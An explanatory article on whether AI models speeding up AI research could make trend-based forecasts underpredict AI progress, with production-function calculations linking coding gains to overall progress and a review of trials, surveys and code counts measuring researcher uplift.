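# AI-accelerated AI research as a reason forecasts may underpredict AI progress

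## Past underestimates of AI progress and what is new about AI-assisted research

AI forecasters estimate how capable artificial intelligence will be at a given date, or when it will reach a given milestone. Much of their work is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a line to past results over time and extending it. In recent years the usual error has been underprediction, in which progress is greater, or a milestone arrives earlier, than forecast. Over the same period, AI companies began using their own models to help build the next ones, at first mostly to write code and then for more of the work around it. This may give forecasts a new reason to underpredict progress, since many trend lines are based on years in which people did nearly all the research.

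The idea of machines improving machines goes back to at least 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes two views of what AI companies do today. Some observers see the early stages of the process Good described, while others see another software tool, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Even without an intelligence explosion, a forecast based on past trends can underpredict progress if models that still need human direction make research noticeably faster than it was when those trends were measured.

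### The record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first scoring, done after 38 short-term questions had resolved. On three AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, language models scored far above what most participants expected. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, years before most participants had thought likely. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across the four AI results, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

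The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. So a general tendency to underestimate technology doesn't explain the AI result. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend. Part of the reason is that many questions concerned quantities that change little, so this is weak evidence about AI in particular. Still, it is consistent with the idea that some past underprediction came from people who put too little trust in the trend. AI-assisted research raises a different concern, because it may make progress faster than the trend predicts.

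Forecasters underestimated AI progress in earlier years too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, to rise from 44% to 57.1% by mid-2022. It reached 67.5%. People can learn from such errors. When Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the contest, made forecasts for 2023, the MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast and the result on a mathematics benchmark at the 41st, both fairly close to the median.

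More recent examples use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 50% of the time. The 80% time horizon uses an 80% success rate instead. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert forecast that the 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so most of the forecast increase had already happened.

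Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, describes a similar experience in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). In January 2026 the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra forecast 24 because recent progress looked faster. Within weeks a new model was measured at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66, and she raised her year-end guess to over 100. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. It used a new, harder set of tasks, so the comparison is loose, but by that figure her January forecast was only slightly low and her hasty revision looks much too high.

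Forecasters underestimated AI progress most in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this miss with 18 months of other forecasts, including Todd's own. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94% by September.

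Not every forecast has underestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, was among the few forecasts that counted on AI to speed up AI research, which in the scenario eventually led to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress had been roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. One reason was that they had overestimated how much AI was already helping with research in early 2025.

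### The usual causes

The best-documented underestimate comes from Bio Anchors, a 2020 model by Cotra that put human-level AI in the 2050s. The forecast depended on effective compute, which is training compute (the computing power used to train a model for use or release) multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. A method that gets the same result from half the computing power therefore doubles effective compute. Bio Anchors projected that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later check against real data, which found growth of 10.7-fold a year. Computing power alone grew 3.6-fold, which matches Cotra's total by coincidence, and methods improved about threefold. Over five years, Cotra's rate multiplies effective compute by about 600, while the later figure multiplies it by about 140,000.

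Most of that gap came from one input. Cotra had assumed that methods improve by about 30% a year, relying mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, and had said that this part of the model had the least work behind it. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version that added a term for AI improving AI, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's version moved the date to 2030. On those figures, correcting the ordinary inputs changed the forecast at least as much as adding the feedback loop did.

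Other causes are equally ordinary. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and so forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. Todd also misread percentages, because on the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Sometimes AI methods themselves change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score so that weak and strong models fit on one scale. Progress accelerated on three of the four measures, and the acceleration coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The trend for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. These three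 measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in other areas.

All of these errors can be explained without AI having done any research, so the long record of underprediction is poor evidence that AI-assisted research has misled forecasters so far. But the record does show that a single wrong growth rate can make a forecast badly wrong, and AI-assisted research could change such a rate.

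### What a fitted line takes for granted

A trend line through capability scores leaves out researchers, computing power and money, but it still works as long as those inputs keep growing as they did before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that past trends held because companies expanded their research workforce at a roughly constant exponential rate while computing power also grew. Each further improvement took more work to find than the last, but the growth in labour and computing power made up for this, so capabilities rose at a steady pace.

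AI can add to research labour on top of hiring. Suppose a laboratory's research staff grows by half every year. If AI also doubles each person's output over one of those years, research labour triples in that year. A trend line can fit the earlier years perfectly and still be too low for this one, because it continues the growth rate that came from hiring alone.

For AI-assisted research to cause underprediction in this way, four things have to be true together:

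1. AI adds real research output: more useful findings and better training methods, beyond a larger pile of code.
2. Other inputs do not cancel the gain.
3. The forecaster fitted the trend before most of the effect arrived.
4. The forecaster made no separate allowance for it.

The first two are claims about AI development. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort yields more capable AI. Each link can be weak. A laboratory needs people to come up with research ideas and experiment compute, the computing power to test them. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but there are only enough chips to test twice as many, much of the labour is wasted. Growth in the older inputs may also slow just as AI starts to contribute. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect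 this of training compute and the human workforce, and by itself it would leave progress below the past trend. AI's help would have to make up that shortfall before it caused any underprediction.

The other two conditions concern the forecaster, and whether they hold depends on the forecast. Davidson's 2023 model and *AI 2027* both explicitly allow for AI-assisted research, so neither can be wrong because it left this out, though either could misjudge the size of the effect. A simple extrapolation of benchmark scores from 2019 to 2024 makes no such allowance. Cotra's 24-hour forecast is somewhere in between, since she started from a long-run trend and then added a few hours because the latest points looked steep.

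### Counting the same help twice

That steepness complicates the reasoning. If AI was already speeding up research while the latest models were being developed, their scores and any trend line fitted to them already include its effect.

Suppose an index rises 10 points a year while people do all the research and 20 points a year once AI helps. A forecaster who fits a trend to only the early years will underpredict by 10 points a year. One who fits two years on either side of the change gets a slope of 15 and underpredicts by 5. One who fits only the later years gets a slope of 20 and predicts the rise correctly. If that last forecaster then adds extra growth for AI-assisted research, they count the same help twice and overpredict. The adjustment should cover only future help beyond what the fitted years already include. If AI's contribution keeps growing, even a slope of 20 will be too low,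 but by much less than a comparison with the early years would suggest.

In practice, nobody can tell where the change in the trend falls. Most of the speed-up that Epoch AI found may have nothing to do with AI-assisted research, since it coincided with a new kind of model. Davidson also attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success). Research tools also improved throughout the period that the older trends cover. If AI is only the next such tool, as the sceptical observers in Toner and colleagues hold, then even a very old trend already accounts for something like it.

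One remedy is to choose the baseline carefully. In Cotra's paraphrase, the safety policy of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. This keeps AI's help out of the comparison, provided one can say when AI began to contribute much. The choice of years now matters a good deal, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. Extrapolating from Anthropic's last twelve months would therefore give a very different forecast from extrapolating from the twelve months before them.

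Comparing pretraining loss with time horizons and capability indices can also help identify why progress speeds up. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict text from a large collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI systems can do draws on this stage and that developers should track it together. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. The gains that reinforcement learning brought to reasoning models should therefore raise time horizons and capability indices without changing pretraining loss. If the loss also starts to fall faster, the cause must be more training compute or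 better pretraining methods, which AI may have helped to find.

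## How faster research work becomes faster AI progress

AI's help with research can affect pretraining loss or a capability index only after several steps. AI first has to speed up particular tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Those speedups have to make researchers more productive overall. Researchers then have to use their extra output and experiment compute to develop better methods, and use those methods and training compute to produce more capable models. Some of the gain is usually lost at each step, because each step also needs something that AI hasn't sped up.

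The gain can be measured at three stages. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises the useful output of a person doing AI research, with computing power held fixed. The software speed-up is how many times faster algorithms and training methods improve. The overall speed-up is how many times faster capabilities improve, counting every input. People describe all three as "a 2x speed-up", but under common assumptions a researcher uplift of 2 raises the overall pace by less than a quarter.

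### From faster tasks to more productive researchers

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half reading, planning, discussing results and deciding what to try next. If AI made coding instantaneous but didn't speed up the rest, the same mix of work would take half as long, so output would only double. The researcher could get more done by changing the mix, for example by running quick trials in place of some careful planning, but only as far as extra code can replace other work.

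Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives total output from the amount of each input. Thomas Kwa of METR applied one, in a note of July 2026, to a figure from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026 the average contributor there merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021 to 2024. The simplest production function with two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas function:

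$$Y = N^{\beta} \times R^{1-\beta}$$

Here *Y* is research output, *N* is the amount of code, *R* is the amount of all other work, and *β* (beta) is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Because *β* is less than 1, each further increase in code adds less than the last. If the other work stays the same and the amount of code rises by a factor *M*, the researcher uplift *U* is

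$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If researchers spend half their time on coding, *β* is 0.5, and eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median answer among people asked, and says the figure is quite uncertain. The calculation also assumes that AI does not help with other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.22.

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes in advance how easily one input can replace another. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function, leaves this open:

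$$Y = \left[\beta N^{\rho} + (1-\beta) R^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

*σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and *ρ* (rho) is *σ* converted to the form the equation uses. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, like left and right shoes, and more of one is worth little without more of the other. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, like butter and margarine.

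Kwa found that the choice of *σ* hardly changes the uplift in this case. Suppose *σ* is 0.5, so that other work holds researchers back. They would then shift much of their coding time to other work, and could only have produced eight times the code if AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The uplift would be 2.75. If *σ* is 3, researchers would spend 95% of their time on coding, so AI need only have made each hour 4.2 times as productive, and the uplift would be 3.07. The two results are close because the eightfold figure already reflects how people chose to spend their time. The eightfold figure also rules out strict complements, because if every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding could only have doubled the amount of code.

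This reasoning assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Both assumptions are doubtful. AI may help more with low-stakes code than with important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7 in Kwa's calculations. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that the amount of real code might be only about 2.5 times what it was, after discounting for more verbose code and code of very little value. By the formula above, the uplift would then be about 1.6.

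An uplift of 2.83 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.83 times as fast at everything, including meetings. Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for each day that passes outside. An uplift of 10 is worth much more than having ten times as many staff, because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence. It is also worth more than having AI do 90% of the work, as Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If AI writes 90% of the code, for instance, people may still spend most of their day working out what to ask for and checking the result. Measuring how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI is also misleading, because some of that work was worth doing only because AI made it easy.

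### From more productive researchers to better methods

Researchers also have to test their ideas, and most tests need chips. Greenblatt estimates the combined effect with another Cobb-Douglas function:

$$S = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

*S* is the software speed-up, *L* is the researcher uplift, and *C* is the factor by which experiment compute rises. Greenblatt makes the two exponents add up to 1, reasoning that if everyone worked ten times as fast and had ten times the compute, research would go ten times as fast. This reasoning leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the fact that running more chips in parallel is somewhat less useful than having faster ones.

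If experiment compute stays fixed, *C* is 1 and drops out. An uplift of 2.83 then gives a software speed-up of 2.83 raised to the power 0.55, which is about 1.77. An uplift of 4 gives about 2.15.

The exponents are Greenblatt's own judgement. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse, and says the choice makes a big difference. An uplift of 2.83 gives a software speed-up of 2.1 if the labour exponent is 0.7, but only 1.4 if it is 0.3. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only thing that improves methods. This amounts to a labour exponent of zero, so researcher uplift would not speed up improvements in methods at all.

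Substitution matters far more here than it did for coding. With Greenblatt's weights in the CES function and experiment compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 gives a software speed-up of about 1.6 if *σ* is 0.5, 1.8 if it is 1 and 1.9 if it is 2. These results are close enough that it would be hard to tell from today's data which *σ* is right. At an uplift of 20, however, the speed-ups are 2.1, 5.2 and 8.5. If *σ* is 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could not exceed a speed-up of about 2.2, because they would be waiting for experiments to finish. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the present and still disagree enormously about what happens once AI does most of the work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* by fitting CES functions to data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Greenblatt thinks research behaves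 more like the Cobb-Douglas case, at least for changes of less than about 30-fold.

Greenblatt's formula compares a company at one moment with the same company at the same moment without AI's help. Assuming that compute stays fixed means assuming that both would have the same chips, so *C* is 1. This is compatible with AI companies buying chips very quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth at OpenAI at about threefold a year.

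Kwa, by contrast, includes ordinary growth in compute. Kwa calculates that if compute rose eightfold in two years while uplift reached about 3.5, AI research would go 5.1 times as fast. That figure is reasonable for the increase in research effort, but it is too high as an estimate of how far progress would exceed the existing trend, because that trend already reflects ordinary compute growth.

A company might, however, buy more experiment compute because its researchers have become faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that we should expect this because each input limits how useful the other can be. If experiment compute rose by the same factor of 2.83 as researcher output, on top of its usual growth, the software speed-up would be 2.83 instead of 1.77. Tadepalli concludes that AI uplift then explains less than half of Anthropic's recent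 acceleration. For predicting capabilities, though, the total acceleration matters more than how much of it comes from AI uplift, and a forecast that assumed only the usual growth in experiment compute would be too low if companies responded in this way.

### From better methods to more capable models

Effective compute has two factors, methods and training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, faster improvement in methods speeds up only part of the growth in effective compute.

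In the later check of Bio Anchors, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, or about 3.4 doublings. Training compute accounted for roughly 1.8 of them and better methods for 1.6. A software speed-up of 1.77 would raise the contribution from methods to about 2.8 doublings, so methods would improve sevenfold a year instead of threefold. The total would rise from 3.4 to 4.6 doublings a year, an overall speed-up of a little under 1.4.

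In general, if methods supply a share *m* of the doublings, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = (1 - m) + m \times S$$

When methods supply exactly half of AI progress, a software speed-up of 1.77 gives an overall speed-up of (1 + 1.77) / 2, or about 1.4. An eightfold increase in code therefore makes progress only about 40% faster, but that would still be enough to make a forecast wrong. If the old trend put a milestone 24 months away and the faster pace began today and held steady, the milestone would arrive in about 17 months.

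Nobody knows precisely what share of AI progress comes from better methods. Greenblatt uses two-thirds, which would make the overall speed-up about 1.5. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, which would put the share very near half if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. But according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some of the statistical assumptions behind estimates of how fast methods improve could shift those estimates by close to a factor of ten.

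The same article questions the split itself, because much of the measured gain from methods may come from a few innovations that work better with more training compute. If so, a laboratory that found such innovations sooner would get less from them until it had the compute for larger training runs. The formula assumes that methods bring the same benefit at any scale of training, so it would overstate the immediate effect of faster research.

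### Working backwards from a doubling

The same formulas give the uplift needed to double the overall pace. If methods supply half the growth and training compute doesn't speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast, since (1 + 3) / 2 is 2. With experiment compute fixed, Greenblatt's formula then requires an uplift of 3 to the power 1/0.55, or a little over 7. With Greenblatt's share of two-thirds, methods need to improve only 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3.

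Cotra did a similar calculation in November 2026, after METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. She estimated that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to produce that doubling, which matches the formula's results for shares of two-thirds and a half. She then widened the range to 2 to 3, because METR's figure was uncertain and AI might not have caused all of the increase. She assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which makes both exponents 0.5, so the uplift is the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9. If AI caused the whole doubling, her assumptions imply an uplift of about 6 to 9.

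She raised the figure again, to perhaps 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months at the higher pace, each improvement takes more work than at the start, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Greenblatt's calculation doesn't include this effect, which explains part of the gap between the two answers.

The table gives the uplift needed to double the overall pace under different assumptions. It holds experiment compute fixed and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

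| Exponent for labour | Methods supply half of growth | Methods supply two-thirds of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

The exponent for labour affects the required uplift most, and it is also one of the numbers with the least evidence. The share of growth supplied by methods matters less within this range, but if it were only a quarter, methods would have to improve five times as fast, and the required uplift under Greenblatt's formula would be about 19. With equal exponents and methods supplying half of growth, doubling experiment compute beyond its usual growth would cut the required uplift from 9 to 4.5. If *σ* were 0.5 instead of 1, with Greenblatt's weights, no uplift would be enough, because the software speed-up could never exceed 2.2.

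These choices explain a public disagreement about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Anthropic reported that staff put their productivity gain from the model at about fourfold, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical. On Greenblatt's preferred numbers, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic's figure is at the pessimistic edge of the range, but it isn't impossible. The top left cell of the table, which uses a share of one half and an exponent that Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, shows that doubling progress would take an uplift of 39. By Greenblatt's account, the figure is about 8 in a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

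Cotra inferred the figure of 10 from the doubling, so it can't also be evidence that AI caused the doubling. If the extra pace came mostly from more experiment compute, the true uplift could be much lower. Checking the inference requires separate evidence of how much more work researchers are getting done.

### What "2x" means at each step

The next table shows what a doubling at each point in the chain would require and what would follow from it. It uses the same assumptions as before: researchers spent half their time coding before AI, AI helps only with code, labour has an exponent of 0.55, experiment compute is fixed, and methods account for half of growth.

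| What doubles | Code output | Researcher uplift | Software speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code output | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Researcher uplift | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Software speed-up | 12 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Overall speed-up | 54 | 7.4 | 3 | 2 |

By this estimate, producing twice as much code increases the overall pace by only about 10%, and doubling the pace through coding alone would take 54 times as much code. Doubling the overall pace is much more plausible if AI also helps design experiments, interpret results and choose what to try next.

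Even specialists sometimes confuse the measures in the table. Kwa suggested that Anthropic would reach the twofold threshold in its safety policy at an uplift of about 3.5. That uplift would double the rate at which methods improve, but the threshold applies to the overall pace of capabilities progress, which also depends on training compute. Under the table's assumptions, an uplift of 3.5 would make Anthropic's overall progress only 1.5 times as fast.

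The wording of surveys can cause the same confusion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of what forecasters expected from faster AI research, defined a "3X acceleration" by the growth of effective compute, which makes it an overall speed-up. Some participants appear to have understood the concepts differently. By the formulas here, tripling the overall pace takes an uplift of about 19. A participant who thought the question was about researchers becoming three times as productive would have been considering an overall speed-up of only 1.4, and might have expected far milder consequences.

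Confusing code output, researcher productivity and overall progress can make a forecast too high or too low. Someone who reads that Anthropic's code output rose eightfold and expects capabilities to improve eight times as fast will predict far too much progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's assessment that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, and stressed that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the table's assumptions, speeding up overall progress that much requires a researcher uplift of nearly 5. A forecaster who mistook the 1.7 for researcher uplift and used it in the formulas would underpredict, raising the expected pace of progress by 17% instead of 70%.

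## How much AI speeds up the people who build it

Researcher uplift is hard to measure because nobody can see what the same people would have achieved in the same months without AI. Researchers have tried to estimate it with randomised trials, surveys and counts of code, and AI companies have begun to publish how much of the work their models do. The main estimates for 2026 range from about 1.4x to 4x.

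### Randomised trials

The earliest of these measurements, a trial METR ran from February to June 2025, found that AI slowed people down. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster (METR, 2026).

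AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is mostly of historical interest. The gap between what people believed and what was measured still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates, though Kwa attributes part of the gap to inexperience with AI.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

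METR considers these results unreliable, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer described avoiding 20-hour tasks that AI could finish in two. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

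A few missing tasks can hide much of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each by hand and nine hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Overall, AI saves about 25% of the time. If the developer keeps the last task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore regards its figures as a likely lower bound. The bias should also get worse as AI improves and people become less willing to work without it, so repeating such trials would be a poor way to track uplift.

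Timing the work has become harder too. Some developers switch to unrelated work while they wait for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. These developers told METR that they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR is considering other designs. If everyone did the same set tasks, developers could no longer hold any back, but the trial wouldn't measure how AI changes what people choose to work on. If METR instead assigned each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up.

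### Self-reported gains

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but respondents have to imagine working without it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. For speed, it asked how many times as long the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3. For value, it asked how many times as much useful work a person gets done with AI, whatever the tasks, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording.

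Gains in speed and gains in value can differ widely even if nobody wastes any time. Suppose AI doubles a researcher's speed at core work and makes small extras, such as interactive charts, 20 times as fast to build. In a 40-hour week, the researcher spends 36 hours on core work and four on extras. By hand, the core work would have taken 72 hours and the extras 80, for a total 3.8 times as long. But if an hour of building extras by hand is only a tenth as useful as an hour of core work by hand, the week's output is worth 80 hours of core work by hand, so its value has only doubled. The researcher is still right to build the extras, because with AI an hour spent on them produces as much value as an hour of core work. Researcher uplift is a gain in value, so surveys that ask about speed will usually overstate it.

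METR's value questions also had problems. Two of them were meant to give matching answers but didn't. One asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and the other asked what fraction of the value would have remained. METR drew its sample largely from GitHub (a site that hosts code), university directories, social media and its staff's professional networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

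Respondents also put their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR's original trial, which was under way in March 2025, found a slowdown. The people and the questions were different, so both findings can be right, but the slowdown is some reason to think 1.3 is too high. METR knows of only one study that has compared self-reports with experimental results for the same people and measure, its own first trial. One result from early 2025 isn't enough to work out how far to discount a survey from 2026.

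Staff at Anthropic report larger gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people in the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that with Claude Mythos Preview they produced four times as much as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude most of the extra work people take on only because AI makes it easy, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys may still think of their current tasks. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

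Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guessed with low confidence that uplift at Anthropic was only about 1.55, and thought well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. Greenblatt also complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll, even though the poll was nearly the only direct public evidence of uplift.

Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey for the opposite purpose, to help argue in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The survey covered fewer than 20 staff. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse choice of answers and the framing of the questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had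 also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgement on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. The March poll had a much larger sample, so only some of these criticisms apply to it, including the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity specialists more than individual researchers. It would also like to try taking AI away from some respondents for a month, to give people a reason to think hard about what it is worth to them.

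### Counting code

Code output can be counted directly rather than estimated from memory or imagination. At Anthropic, the average contributor's merged code per day stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It then rose to 2.5 times that level by the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and later the eightfold figure that Kwa used. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, compared with a few per cent before February 2025.

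Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, and one of its own examples shows why. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work wouldn't otherwise have happened, evidently because the fixes, though useful, didn't justify four years of an engineer's time.

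Code output has also grown sharply outside the AI companies. Programmers recorded about a billion changes on GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. A large rise in code output at one laboratory is therefore weak evidence of faster research unless other evidence connects the code to research output.

Kwa's estimate of 2.83 attempts to make that connection. It is partly luck that the estimate hardly depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution. For values of *σ* near 1, Kwa shows that the uplift *U* changes as follows:

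$$\Delta \ln U \approx \beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

*M* is again the rise in code output and *β* the share of time spent on coding before AI. The two terms in the square brackets represent opposite effects of a higher *σ*. A higher *σ* implies that AI sped up each hour of coding by less, which lowers the estimate of uplift. But it also means that researchers benefit more from any given gain in coding speed, which raises the estimate. The effects cancel when ln *M* is 2, or when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. At an eightfold rise they nearly cancel, and raising *σ* by 1 changes the estimated uplift by only about 2%.

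If code output keeps growing, they will stop cancelling. The table gives Kwa's results for an eightfold rise. The last column applies the same formulas to a hypothetical 30-fold rise.

| *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding (8x code) | Share of time spent coding (8x code) | Uplift (8x code) | Uplift (30x code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 | 5.5 |
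| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 | 10.7 |

With 30 times the code, the uplift could range from under 3 times to over 10 times. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divide their time, because each value of *σ* implies a different share of time spent coding. Kwa considers a 3.5% share implausibly low, which makes strong complementarity between code and other work unlikely.

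A more serious doubt is whether eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift drops below 2 when the increase in useful code is less than fourfold. Kwa thinks verbose code, barely useful code and badly spent time could each plausibly cause this.

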